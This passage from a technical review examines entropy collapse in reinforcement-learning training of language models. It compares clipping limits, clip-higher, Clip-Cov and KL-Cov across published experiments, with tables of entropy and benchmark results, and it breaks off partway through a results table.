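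The link should be weaker on hard problems, where the model's usual approach fails and its preferred tokens earn no more reward than the others. Cui and colleagues checked this by splitting prompts into three groups by the model's accuracy, and found that the covariance was larger for easy prompts than for hard ones. It also shrank during training but stayed positive, so entropy kept falling, only more slowly.

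A small training set might have a similar effect to an easy one, because the model soon learns to solve problems that appear repeatedly. Jin and colleagues found that entropy ended lower when they used smaller training sets. In most of their comparisons, entropy was also lower when they chose similar problems instead of random ones.

One of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the covariance account. They trained the same model in two separate runs, one using only tokens with advantages of zero or more and the other using only tokens with advantages of zero or less. Entropy fell from 0.37 to 0.015 in the first run and rose from 0.37 to 0.88 in the second. They conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. The difference was larger with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the final entropies were 0.028 and 2.18.

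The simplified theory predicts that training on correct responses and training on wrong ones should change entropy in the same direction. If correct responses contain more than their share of likely tokens, then wrong ones contain more than their share of unlikely tokens, and making those even less likely also narrows the distribution. The rise to 0.88 contradicts this prediction. Clipping may partly explain the rise, because these runs made four updates per round. Only the upper clip can act when all advantages are positive, and only the lower clip can act when all are negative. Repeating both runs with one update per round would show how much of the difference remains without clipping.

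### Three tests of the covariance account

Three groups have compared the covariance with the change in entropy during training, with very different results.

| Test | What the covariance uses | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | whole responses and their advantages | one training step | curves of similar shape |
| Jin and colleagues | sampled tokens and their advantages | one training step | generally small rank correlations |
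| Yu and colleagues | the full vocabulary and the change in logits | between saved checkpoints | correct sign in 42 of 44 cases, R² of 0.937 |

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, on-policy and without clipping. They treated each response as a single action, calculated the covariance within each prompt's group of responses, and averaged it over the batch. Both the covariance and the drop in entropy per step started large and later settled at a lower level. Their abstract describes the two as matching exactly, but they show only a pair of curves and report no correlation coefficient or fitted slope. Many quantities start high and level off during training, so a shared shape is weak support for a causal link. The formula also applies to next-token distributions, and a covariance over whole responses only approximates the covariance it uses.

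Jin and colleagues looked for a closer match by comparing the entropy change to both versions of the covariance, with and without the extra factor of $\pi$, in five training setups. The rank correlations, which measure whether steps with a larger covariance tend to have a larger fall in entropy, were generally small in all five.

They hypothesise that the optimiser is responsible. The theory assumes stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. They trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight and uses momentum, so a step may depend more on earlier batches than on the current one. This explanation is plausible. Training the same model with stochastic gradient descent, or comparing averages over windows of ten or twenty steps, would test it.

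The measurement may also be part of the problem. The formula uses the covariance over all the tokens available at one position, but a rollout contains only one token per position. A covariance over sampled tokens therefore mixes positions, and some of it reflects differences between easy and difficult parts of a text. Noise is another problem, because most of the fall in entropy happens early in training, and a rank correlation over a whole run gives each step of the long flat stretch afterwards as much weight as each step of the steep drop.

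Yu and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six algorithms and evaluated each run on a fixed set of 200 prompts, before training and at four later checkpoints. They excluded one run that broke down, which left 11 runs with four transitions each. They calculated the covariance over the full vocabulary, using the logit change between neighbouring checkpoints. The prediction had the right sign in 42 of the 44 transitions. The slope of the fitted line was 0.993, where 1 would be perfect, and the median relative error was 12.7%.

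This match is much closer than the other two, but it tests a different claim. The comparison appears to take the logit changes from the trained models rather than predict them from advantages. It therefore confirms the step from logits to entropy, which is calculus, and shows that a first-order formula stays accurate even over long stretches of training. It doesn't test whether the advantages caused those logit changes. Each algorithm and model size also had only one training run.

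The strong and weak results are therefore compatible. Increases in the logits of likely tokens account for the fall in entropy. The overall trend and the comparison of easy and hard prompts support the claim that these logits increase because likely tokens have higher advantages, but Jin and colleagues could not confirm this step by step.

### Collapse with one update per round

Experiments with one update per round give more direct evidence about the clip, because they remove its effect without relying on the covariance formula.

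In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the *DAPO* problems, using either one or eight updates per round. The two entropy curves were very similar. Both started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon settled near zero.

That result shows that entropy can collapse without a clip, but it may not show that the clip had no effect in the run with eight updates, because the two runs may have used different learning rates. Xu and colleagues list a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ for methods with one update per round and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for those with eight, a ratio of √8. If they used the same settings for this comparison, the run with one update per round took larger steps, which would make up for some of the missing updates.

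Luo and colleagues followed one-update training for much longer. Their baseline was GRPO without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and each batch contained 8 responses to each of 64 problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy approached zero over the first 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, peaked at about the same time and then levelled off.

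The same decline appeared in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and in a model that used tools over several turns, though its speed varied a lot. The entropy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned to write long chains of reasoning before this training, was only just below 0.2 after 5,000 steps. So even without clipping, the starting model strongly affects how quickly entropy collapses.

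Luo and colleagues also describe how the decline in entropy reinforces itself. Even without clipping, the model samples rare tokens less often as its distribution narrows, so there are fewer of the updates that would widen it again.

### How much does the clip add?

Jin and colleagues ran the comparison that comes closest to separating the clip's effect from that of the rest of training. In addition to their runs with one and four updates per round, they trained with four updates per round and no clip. The last column expresses each entropy as how often a four-way choice would occur, as in the earlier example.

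| Run | Token entropy | One four-way choice every |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.366 | 4 tokens |
| 1 update per round, clip inactive | 0.118 | 12 tokens |
| 4 updates per round, clip removed | 0.067 | 21 tokens |
| 4 updates per round, both limits at 0.2 | 0.018 | 77 tokens |

The clip's share of the entropy collapse depends on whether the fall is measured in absolute or relative terms. Entropy fell by 0.348 between the untrained model and the last run in the table. Training with one update per round accounts for 71% of that fall, moving to four updates without a clip for 15%, and adding the clip for 14%. The clip looks far more important in relative terms. One-update training cut entropy to about a third of its starting value, the extra updates cut it by a further factor of 1.8, and the clip cut what was left by a factor of 3.8.

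The relative measure is probably more useful for judging exploration late in training, when little entropy is left and each remaining choice makes up a larger share of it. Both sets of figures are imprecise because each row is a single run and the starting entropy comes from a separate sample of 1,000 prompts. The comparison also removes the upper and lower clips together, so it measures only their net effect. Because the two tend to push entropy in opposite directions, the upper clip alone may lower entropy by more than the comparison shows.

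Extra updates also lowered entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0.136 with one update per round to 0.050 with two and 0.038 with four. This model has no run without the clip, so the clip's share of the fall is unknown.

In a run with the upper limit raised, Xu and colleagues used a first-order formula to estimate how each clipped token would have changed entropy if it had kept its gradient. Most tokens clipped at the upper limit would have raised entropy, while most clipped at the lower limit would have reduced it. This is evidence that the upper clip adds to the decline in entropy by removing updates that would have slowed it.

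The clip may have such a large effect on the remaining entropy because updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it nearly cancel. Luo and colleagues tested how sensitive this balance is by multiplying the advantages of the least likely tokens in correct responses (the bottom 10% by default) by a constant. With one update per round, a factor of 1.01 slowed the decline in entropy, and a factor of 1.05 made entropy rise steadily.

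Adding 5% to the weight of a tenth of the tokens is equivalent to adding 0.5% to the total weight of the correct responses. The clipped shares of 0.3% to 1% mentioned earlier look large enough by comparison to shift the balance, although they come from other models and count tokens clipped at either limit.

Even without clipping, a reward that favours likely tokens can bring entropy close to zero, given enough steps or a high enough learning rate. A symmetric clip makes the collapse faster and deeper in runs that reuse each batch for several updates, sometimes by a large amount. Raising the clip's upper limit has no effect in a run with one update per round.

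## What happens when the upper limit is raised?

In a run with several updates per round, the simplest way to weaken the upper clip is to raise its limit. *DAPO* left ε_low at 0.2 and raised ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28, a change called clip-higher. It needs no extra computation, and many later training runs copied it.

### What clip-higher did in DAPO

The DAPO team trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy fell quickly when both limits were 0.2, but it stayed higher with clip-higher, and the model's responses were more varied. In later runs entropy rose slowly, and the team found that this rise went with better accuracy.

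The effect on accuracy is much less clear. The full system scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO, but clip-higher was one of five changes. The team added the changes one after another and measured average accuracy over 32 samples per problem.

| Change added | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary GRPO) | 30 | |
| overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| clip-higher | 38 | +2 |
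| soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
| token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Overlong filtering ignores responses cut off by the length limit, whereas GRPO would penalize them as wrong. Soft overlong punishment subtracts a penalty that grows as a response nears the limit. Token-level loss gives every token the same weight, so a long response counts for more than a short one. Dynamic sampling discards problems whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples new problems until the batch is full.

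Clip-higher therefore accounts for 2 of the 20 points, and even that gain is uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and each score averages 32 responses per problem, or 960 in total. If the responses are independent, sampling gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 2.2 points. Scores would also vary between training runs with different random seeds, but *DAPO* reports only one score per row, so the size of that variation can't be estimated from its results.

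A cumulative table also measures each change only in combination with those above it. Clip-higher might contribute more or less than two points to the finished system. It could contribute more because dynamic sampling needs problems on which some responses succeed and others fail, and varied responses make such problems more common. The table has no row for the full system without clip-higher, which would show how much it contributes.

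### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues tested clip-higher separately from DAPO's other changes. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an "aligned" version that had already been instruction-tuned. They trained the models with the PPO loss on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks.

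Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 barely changed entropy in the base models and sometimes lowered their accuracy. In the aligned models, it clearly slowed the fall in entropy, and accuracy improved on both the easy and the medium training problems.

The accuracy gains can't have been large. Under the standard settings, training raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about 2%, since they were already good at these problems. The results are also smoothed curves, and the bands around them show how much a curve oscillates, which is weak evidence of how much repeated runs would differ.

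Clipping affects only about 0.3% of tokens in base models. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that these models are also less able to find good new solutions, even when they have room to explore.

The clipping rate is the more convincing explanation, because other base models respond strongly to clip-higher. DAPO's Qwen2.5-32B and Jin and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-7B were both base models, and the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose well above its starting value under clip-higher. The strength of the response probably depends on how often clipping occurs, which depends on the number of updates per round, the learning rate and the model.

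*Tricks or Traps?* lists a global batch of 1,024 responses, which is exactly one round of sampling (128 problems with 8 responses each). If each gradient update used that whole batch, every ratio would be close to 1 and only numerical mismatch could trigger the clip. That would explain why clipping was so rare in the base models, although it would make the effect on the aligned models harder to explain.

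They also varied the limit in the aligned models from 0.2 to 0.32. The 4-billion-parameter model improved steadily as the limit rose and did best at 0.32, while the 8-billion-parameter model showed no such trend and did best at 0.28. They describe the smaller model's pattern as a possible "scaling law", but results from one model over a narrow range of limits can't establish one. The smaller model also did best at the highest limit tested, so an even higher one might have worked better.

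### Why DAPO left the lower limit alone

Raising ε_high lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. *DAPO* does not raise ε_low as well, because a larger value would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, and the model would stop sampling them.

Raising ε_low and raising ε_high have opposite effects on entropy, even though both weaken the clip. The lower clip stops updates from pushing down the probability of a token in a wrong response once it has fallen far enough. With ε_low at 0.2, a token that falls to the limit in every round keeps 80% of its probability each time and has 11% left after ten rounds. Raising ε_low to 0.28 reduces this to 72% per round, which leaves under 4% after ten.

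Most tokens that lose probability this way were already unlikely, because a single token dominates at most positions. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before training, the dominant token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions. Making the other tokens even less likely sharpens the distribution, so entropy falls when ε_low is larger and rises when it is smaller.

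The terminology in this literature is easy to misread. Jin and colleagues report that raising the lower clipping threshold mitigates entropy collapse. Their threshold is the bound 1 − ε_low, so raising it means reducing ε_low.

*DAPO*'s reasoning rules out only a larger ε_low. A smaller one should also keep entropy up, because it protects unlikely tokens earlier. Jin and colleagues and Park and colleagues both tested this prediction.

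### Moving one limit at a time

Jin and colleagues compared five versions of the clip on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per round. Clip-Higher uses DAPO's limits. Clip-Lower raises ε_low by the same 0.08, Clip-Tighter reduces ε_low by 0.08, and Clip-Free has no clip. The fourth column shows a token's probability, relative to its starting value, after it rises to the upper limit in one round and falls to the lower limit in the next. The last column shows the average over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

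| Version | ε_low | ε_high | Rise, then fall | Final entropy | Mean@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.02 | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Clip-Lower | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.016 | 43.9 |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.12 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.047 | 42.2 |
| Clip-Free | none | none | | 0.067 | 45.0 |

Each change moved entropy in the expected direction, but in this run changing the upper limit had a much larger effect. Raising ε_high by 0.08 multiplied the final entropy by 30, while reducing ε_low by 0.08 multiplied it by 2.6. The fourth column can't explain this difference, since its values favour unlikely tokens slightly more under Clip-Tighter than under Clip-Higher.

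Clip-Free removes both limits. This gives tokens whose probability is rising more room than Clip-Higher does, but it also removes the protection for tokens whose probability is falling, and entropy ended at an eighth of the Clip-Higher value. The lower limit therefore has to stay in place for the higher upper limit to have its full effect.

Park and colleagues isolated the two clips more carefully with a single-update experiment. They took checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B from three training runs, along with stored rollouts and their true rewards. They first made one on-policy update from each checkpoint, during which clipping has no effect. They then made four copies of the model and optimiser state and applied the same second update to each, with no clip, only the lower clip, only the upper clip, or both, so any difference between the copies must come from the clipping.

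| Clip switched on | Entropy change, other clip off | Entropy change, other clip on |
|---|---|---|
| lower clip | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| upper clip | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

These are averages over 18 combinations of checkpoint and rollout batch, about 400,000 tokens in all. The upper clip's effect was two to three times as large as the lower clip's, so switching on both lowered entropy by about 0.0009 in one update. This small effect can add up because a run makes thousands of updates, and the clip acts more often later in each round.

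In the experiment, the effects also went in the predicted directions with shared weights and AdamW. This addresses the objection that theoretical accounts of the clip usually assume separate logits and plain gradient steps.

Park and colleagues ran full training on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using 16 updates per round. They switched off the upper clip by setting ε_high to infinity, and the lower clip by setting ε_low to 1, since the ratio can't fall below zero. Compared with the baseline, entropy was higher without the upper clip and lower without the lower clip, averaged over three runs per setting. The order was the same for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in runs with a small penalty for drifting from the reference model.

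They then trained the same Qwen model with 15 combinations of ε_high (0.2, 0.25 and 0.3) and ε_low (0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3). Across most of these combinations, entropy rose gradually with ε_high and fell gradually with ε_low. Adjusting the two limits can therefore control entropy crudely, without an additional term in the objective.

### Entropy that still falls

Entropy fell in the GSM8K runs even without an upper clip. Park and colleagues explain how this can happen with a first-order formula that splits the change in entropy into parts due to the reward, the lower clip and the upper clip. Removing the upper clip sets its part to zero, but the part due to the reward remains and can still lower entropy.

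This seems to conflict with the results of Jin and colleagues, where a modest increase to 0.28 raised entropy from 0.37 before training to 0.54 at the end. The choice of training problems may explain part of the difference. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between log-probability and advantage is larger for easy prompts, and GSM8K is far easier than the competition problems in DAPO's dataset. If the reward has a stronger effect on entropy for easy problems, the clipping limit would have less influence. The models and the number of updates per round also differed, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

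Clip-higher slowed the decline in entropy for the aligned models in *Tricks or Traps?*, which puts them between these cases. Raising the limit weakens one of the forces on entropy, and whether entropy then falls, holds steady or rises depends on how strong the others are.

### Entropy that grows without use

The opposite failure is entropy that keeps rising. In the 15-setting grid, entropy exploded whenever ε_low was 0.1 but never when it was 0.15, at every upper limit Park and colleagues tested. They suggest that training has a stable and an unstable regime, and that the boundary between them depends on both limits.

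With ε_low at 0.1 and ε_high at 0.2, a token that rises to one limit and then falls to the other ends at 1.08 times its starting probability. With 0.15 and 0.3, it ends at 1.105 times, yet only the first setting exploded. So the balance between the limits doesn't determine stability by itself, and a very tight lower clip seems to add a separate risk.

The entropy explosion may occur because the lower clip stops training from suppressing bad tokens. If a rare, nonsensical token appears in a wrong response and other updates have already reduced its probability by 10%, an ε_low of 0.1 prevents that response from reducing it further. As entropy rises, the model samples more such tokens, and the clip limits their suppression in the same way. Park and colleagues don't test this explanation, and Jin and colleagues saw no explosion with an ε_low of 0.12.

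Entropy can rise after clip-higher for reasons other than the clip. *DAPO*, which associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition, traces some of the excess to GRPO's original loss weighting. That weighting counts every response equally, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. Long, rambling responses therefore receive little penalty per token, and both entropy and response length grew in an unhealthy way until the team introduced a token-level loss.

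Jin and colleagues' results show that entropy can also grow without obvious damage or much benefit. Their Clip-Higher model ended with 30 times the entropy of the default model. On average across the mathematics benchmarks, its mean@64 was one point lower and its pass@64 was 2.5 points higher, but the differences between benchmarks were large.

| Benchmark | Default, mean@64 | Clip-Higher, mean@64 |
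|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 31.4 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| MATH500 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 75.4 | 67.6 |
| Minerva Math | 31.1 | 30.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 12.4 | 5.9 |

On AIME 2024, the benchmark used in the DAPO ablation, clip-higher raised accuracy by 1.9 points, almost exactly the gain *DAPO* found with a much larger model. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, it lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points. Accuracy on coding problems, which were not part of the training, fell by half. Each column comes from one training run, and AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so the individual differences are rough, but they still show how much the measured effect of clip-higher can depend on the benchmark.

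In this setting, the full DAPO recipe ended with an entropy of 0.479 and averaged 44.0 on mathematics, the same as Clip-Higher and below ordinary GRPO's 45.0. On AIME 2024 it gained 2.6 points over GRPO, compared with 20 in the original ablation. The smaller model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which may have left less to gain.

Jin and colleagues also found that extra updates per round made entropy fall further when both limits were 0.2, but rise faster when the upper limit was 0.28. A limit that keeps entropy steady with four updates per round may therefore let it drift with sixteen. They criticise clip-higher for pushing entropy up without a target, which means nothing in the method stops the rise at a useful level.

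### Instability without an upper limit

Removing the upper limit entirely is risky because the probability ratio multiplies the gradient. If earlier updates in a round have raised a token's probability to five times its old value, then without an upper clip, a positive advantage produces a gradient about five times the usual size, pushing the probability up further. A token whose probability is falling doesn't have this problem, because its gradient shrinks along with its ratio.

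Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give a sense of how large ratios can become. In their simplified model of training, which divides each token's advantage by its old probability, the ratio after one update can be as high as

$$R_{\max} = e^{\eta/\pi_{\min}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the old policy gives to any token. With a step size of 0.001 and a smallest probability of 0.01, the bound is 1.11, and an ordinary clip would never act. With a smallest probability of 0.0001, it is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. These are worst cases, and real updates to shared weights behave differently, but the exponential shows why the rarest tokens are the main threat once the limit is gone.

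The experiments suggest that the danger of raising the limit depends on how far the model moves within a round. Jin and colleagues trained without any clip (Clip-Free) at four updates per round. They saw no instability, and accuracy matched the default's. They conclude that the clip isn't needed for stability when there are few off-policy updates.

Park and colleagues made 16 updates per round, and their results varied more. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting. The standard deviation of its mean accuracy on MATH500 was 2 points with both clips on, 11 without the upper clip and 12.5 without the lower one. With only three runs, one bad run could produce most of that spread, but the variation is still a reason not to generalize from Clip-Free's success at four updates.

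### Is 0.28 a good default?

*DAPO* says that clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28 balance exploration against exploitation, but it doesn't compare 0.28 with other values. Liu, Liu and colleagues observe that most later work simply adopted 0.28. In 2026, Qi and colleagues still used 0.2 and 0.28 as the baseline for their experiments on unlikely tokens.

The popularity of 0.28 as the upper limit is weak evidence that it is the best value. In the few direct comparisons, 0.28 was best for one aligned model and 0.32 for a smaller aligned model, while neither base model in the same study benefited from 0.28. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.28 raised entropy well above its starting point, so a value between 0.2 and 0.28 might have kept entropy steadier.

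The number also has no special mathematical significance. It is slightly above 0.25, the value that would balance an ε_low of 0.2. In Park and colleagues' grid, entropy changed gradually between upper limits of 0.2 and 0.3, with no sign of a threshold.

A change in the model, the difficulty of the problems or the number of updates per round is a good reason to choose the upper limit again. A short trial that tracks entropy can show whether 0.28 is too low or too high. The right value may also shift during training, which is why some later methods adjust the limits as they go.

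## How do Clip-Cov and KL-Cov choose which tokens to restrain?

Clip-higher changes entropy indirectly, by letting the probabilities of rewarded tokens rise further before clipping removes their gradient. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov instead use the covariance formula to give every sampled token a score, which estimates how much its update will lower entropy. They then restrain a few of the tokens with high scores. Cui and colleagues, who introduced both methods, restrained at most 0.2% of the tokens in each batch.

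The paper that introduced Clip-Cov and KL-Cov first tested two older remedies that act on every token. The first was an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards uncertainty. It had little effect at coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than the other baselines. The second was a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which also steadied entropy but lowered accuracy.

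### The score

For a batch of sampled tokens, the score of token $y_i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \Big(\ln \pi(y_i) - \overline{\ln \pi}\Big)\Big(\hat{A}_i - \overline{A}\Big)$$

where the bars mark averages over all tokens in the batch. The average score is the covariance between log-probability and advantage, so each score is one token's contribution to it. The trainer already has both numbers for every token, which makes the score almost free to compute.

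Cui and colleagues measured how unevenly the scores are distributed at the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B. The last column below is each group's size times its mean score, divided by the batch average of 0.003. That average has only one significant digit, so the column's values are approximate.

| Tokens, ranked by score | Mean score | Group total, relative to the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| top 0.02% | 5.654 | 0.4 |
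| top 0.2% | 3.112 | 2 |
| top 2% | 1.385 | 9 |
| top 20% | 0.351 | 23 |
| top 50% | 0.152 | 25 |
| all | 0.003 | 1 |

They conclude that a few outliers play the dominant part in the collapse. The table supports this only in the sense that the top 0.2% of tokens add up to twice the net covariance, so the total would be negative without them. But the positive scores add up to at least 25 times the net, and negative scores cancel nearly all of that. The top 0.2% hold at most 8% of the positive total, and the top 2% at most 36%. The outliers matter because positive and negative scores almost balance, as they did in the experiments where Luo and colleagues reversed the trend in entropy with a 5% change in the weight of a few tokens.

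### The two procedures

Clip-Cov removes gradients. At each update it works as follows:

1. Compute the score of every token in the mini-batch.
2. Find the tokens with scores between 1 and 5.
3. From these, choose tokens at random until they make up 0.02% of the mini-batch, or one token in 5,000.
4. Remove the gradients of the chosen tokens and apply the ordinary clipped objective to the rest.

KL-Cov keeps the gradients but adds a cost:

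1. Compute the scores as before.
2. Rank the tokens and take the top 0.2% (for the 7-billion-parameter model) or the top 0.02% (for the 32-billion-parameter model).
3. For these tokens, subtract a penalty for moving away from the old policy, with a coefficient β of 1.
4. Train all other tokens on the plain product of ratio and advantage.

In the main experiments, each update used 256 responses. If these averaged 1,000 tokens, Clip-Cov would drop 51 of the 256,000 tokens, and KL-Cov at the 7B setting would penalise 512. Clip-Cov rounds down the number of tokens to drop, so at the same fraction it would drop none from a batch of fewer than 5,000.

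Clip-Cov and KL-Cov can restrain quite different tokens. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had a mean score of 5.65, above Clip-Cov's upper bound of 5, so Clip-Cov skips many of the tokens that KL-Cov picks first. Tokens ranked between the top 0.2% and the top 2% average about 1.2, so perhaps 1% of all tokens fall within Clip-Cov's band, and it removes only around one in fifty of those.

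Cui and colleagues write KL-Cov's penalty as a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Their pseudo-code uses a simpler quantity, the absolute change in the sampled token's log-probability, $|\ln r|$. With this version, the total push on the token's log-probability is

$$r\hat{A} - \beta\,\text{sign}(\ln r)$$

The second term pulls a token back towards its old probability with constant strength. If a token with an advantage of −1 has already lost 10% of its probability, the reward pushes it down with strength 0.9 and the penalty pushes it up with strength 1, so its probability rises slightly. With an advantage of −2, the downward push is 1.8, so the probability keeps falling, but more slowly. On the first update of a round, the ratio is 1 and the penalty has no gradient. KL-Cov, like the ordinary clip, therefore does nothing when each round has only one update.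 Clip-Cov can still act in that case because its rule doesn't depend on the ratio.

Another difference appears only in the pseudo-code. Clip-Cov keeps PPO's clip for the tokens it doesn't remove, whereas KL-Cov has no clip. If the experiments followed the pseudo-code, KL-Cov differs from GRPO in two ways: it adds a KL penalty and removes the clip. Removing the clip can raise entropy even without a penalty, and did so by a factor of 3.8 in the runs by Jin and colleagues.

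Cui and colleagues could adjust entropy with either method. It rose when Clip-Cov removed a larger fraction of tokens or when KL-Cov used a larger coefficient, and it was steadier with KL-Cov. They found no relationship between the level of entropy they set and the model's accuracy.

### Which tokens score highest

A token's score is positive when its two factors have the same sign, so likely tokens in rewarded responses and unlikely tokens in penalised ones score high. Training on either kind of token sharpens the distribution.

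Suppose a batch has only four tokens, two with an advantage of 1 and two with an advantage of −1. The mean advantage is 0 and the mean log-probability is −1.54. The last column of the table gives the scores for the same four tokens in a larger batch with a mean log-probability of −0.2.

| Probability | Advantage | Log-probability | Score, four-token batch | Score, mean of −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
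| 0.95 | +1 | −0.05 | +1.49 | +0.15 |
| 0.05 | +1 | −3.00 | −1.46 | −2.80 |
| 0.90 | −1 | −0.11 | −1.43 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | −1 | −3.00 | +1.46 | +2.80 |

In the four-token batch, the confident rewarded token and the rare penalised token score about the same. In the larger batch, the rare penalised token scores 19 times as high.

The larger batch is the realistic one. The mean log-probability of sampled tokens is roughly minus the token entropy, so a mean of −0.2 corresponds to an entropy of 0.2, which is within the range of the runs described earlier. No log-probability can exceed zero, so a confident token can lie above the mean by at most the entropy. Its score can't exceed

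$$H \times (\hat{A}_i - \overline{A})$$

where $H$ is the batch's token entropy. A rare token has no such limit, because its log-probability can fall as far as the model allows.

With 8 responses per problem, as in Cui and colleagues' experiments, the largest possible advantage is about 2.65, which a response gets when it is the only correct one. If the mean advantage is zero and entropy is 0.37, the value for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, a rewarded token can score at most 0.97, just below the threshold of 1 at which Clip-Cov can select it. This maximum is a little higher if the mean advantage is negative, which happens when wrong responses are longer than correct ones, but it falls as entropy drops during training.

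The extreme scores therefore belong almost entirely to rare tokens in penalised responses. This is an inference from the definition of the score. Cui and colleagues do not report it, but their measurements support it. For a rewarded token to score 5.65, the average of their top 0.02%, entropy would have to be above 2, nearly six times its starting value. At an entropy of 0.37, a penalised token reaches the same score with a probability of about 0.002 if its advantage is −1, or about 0.08 if it belongs to the only wrong response among eight.

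### Evidence from failed responses

Yu and colleagues provide a partial check by separating tokens from successful and failed responses and calculating how much of the positive covariance in each set came from its top 1% of tokens. Across the trained models that hadn't broken down, the share was 4.6% to 18.2% in successful responses and 70.4% to 99.3% in failed ones.

This pattern is expected given the ceiling. If no rewarded token can score much more than the others, the top 1% can't hold a large share of the total. In failed responses, a few very unlikely tokens can hold most of it. The difference existed before reinforcement learning, when the top 1% in the 7-billion-parameter model held 2.7% of the total for rewarded responses and 43.2% for failed ones. After training with GRPO, the shares were 9.9% and 91.8%.

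The highest figures need correcting because they come from GTPO, an algorithm under which so many tokens in failed responses had tied scores that the "top 1%" contained more than half of them. Without GTPO, the range for failed responses is 70.4% to 93.2%.

The check is also indirect, because Yu and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each set. Their shares describe how concentrated the covariance is within failed responses, not how much of a whole batch's top 1% comes from those responses. Recording the advantage's sign for each token that Clip-Cov or KL-Cov selects would answer the question directly and take one extra line of logging.

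### A different picture of what the methods do

Descriptions of these methods usually emphasise tokens the model was already confident about. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) explains high covariance as a sign that the model is reinforcing such a choice, which would mean that Clip-Cov limits overconfidence. But if the inference above is right, Clip-Cov mostly stops training from suppressing rare tokens that happened to appear in wrong responses.

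Clip-Cov therefore protects unlikely tokens in wrong responses, as the lower clip does. The lower clip acts only after a token has lost a fifth of its probability in the current round, while Clip-Cov can remove the gradient from the start. Clip-higher instead affects rare tokens in correct responses. Cui and colleagues put the average score of the tokens that clip-higher lets back in at about −0.03. This is negative, as expected, but much closer to zero than the −2.80 of the rare rewarded token in the example, so many of these tokens may not be very unlikely.

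*Two is better than one* (2026), which uses KL-Cov in a training framework with several rewards, names both kinds of high-scoring token. It attributes the collapse to the confident rewarded tokens and says the rare penalised ones contribute no effective gradient. However, the gradient formula implies that the rare tokens have the larger gradient. The gradient on a sampled token's own logit is 95% of the advantage when the token's probability is 0.05, and 5% when it is 0.95.

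Confident rewarded tokens may still contribute to entropy collapse. They are far more numerous, and their small scores may add up to a large part of the covariance. A method that restrains only the extreme tail does not reduce that part, but offsets it by preserving rare tokens elsewhere.

Some of those rare tokens should be suppressed, such as an arithmetic mistake that made the response wrong. The score can't separate such a mistake from a sensible step that didn't lead to a correct answer. Clip-Cov reduces this problem by choosing tokens at random, so most such mistakes keep their gradients.

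The score can also select tokens whose suppression wouldn't lower entropy, because it compares a token with the batch average instead of with the alternatives at its own position. If four tokens at a position each have a probability of 0.25, entropy there is at its maximum, so a small change in any one token's probability has no first-order effect on it. Yet in a batch with a mean log-probability of −0.2, a token sampled there with an advantage of −1 scores 1.19, which is within Clip-Cov's band. Clip-Cov may therefore restrain updates at positions where the model had several plausible continuations, whether or not those updates would have narrowed the options.

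### The four-way comparison

Cui and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary GRPO and with clip-higher at an upper limit of 0.28. They trained the Qwen2.5 models on the *DAPO* problems. Each round used 256 problems, with 8 responses per problem, and made 8 updates. The AIME and AMC scores are averages over 32 samples per problem. On the other benchmarks, the model gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely token.

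For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores in percent were:

| Benchmark | GRPO | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.2 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
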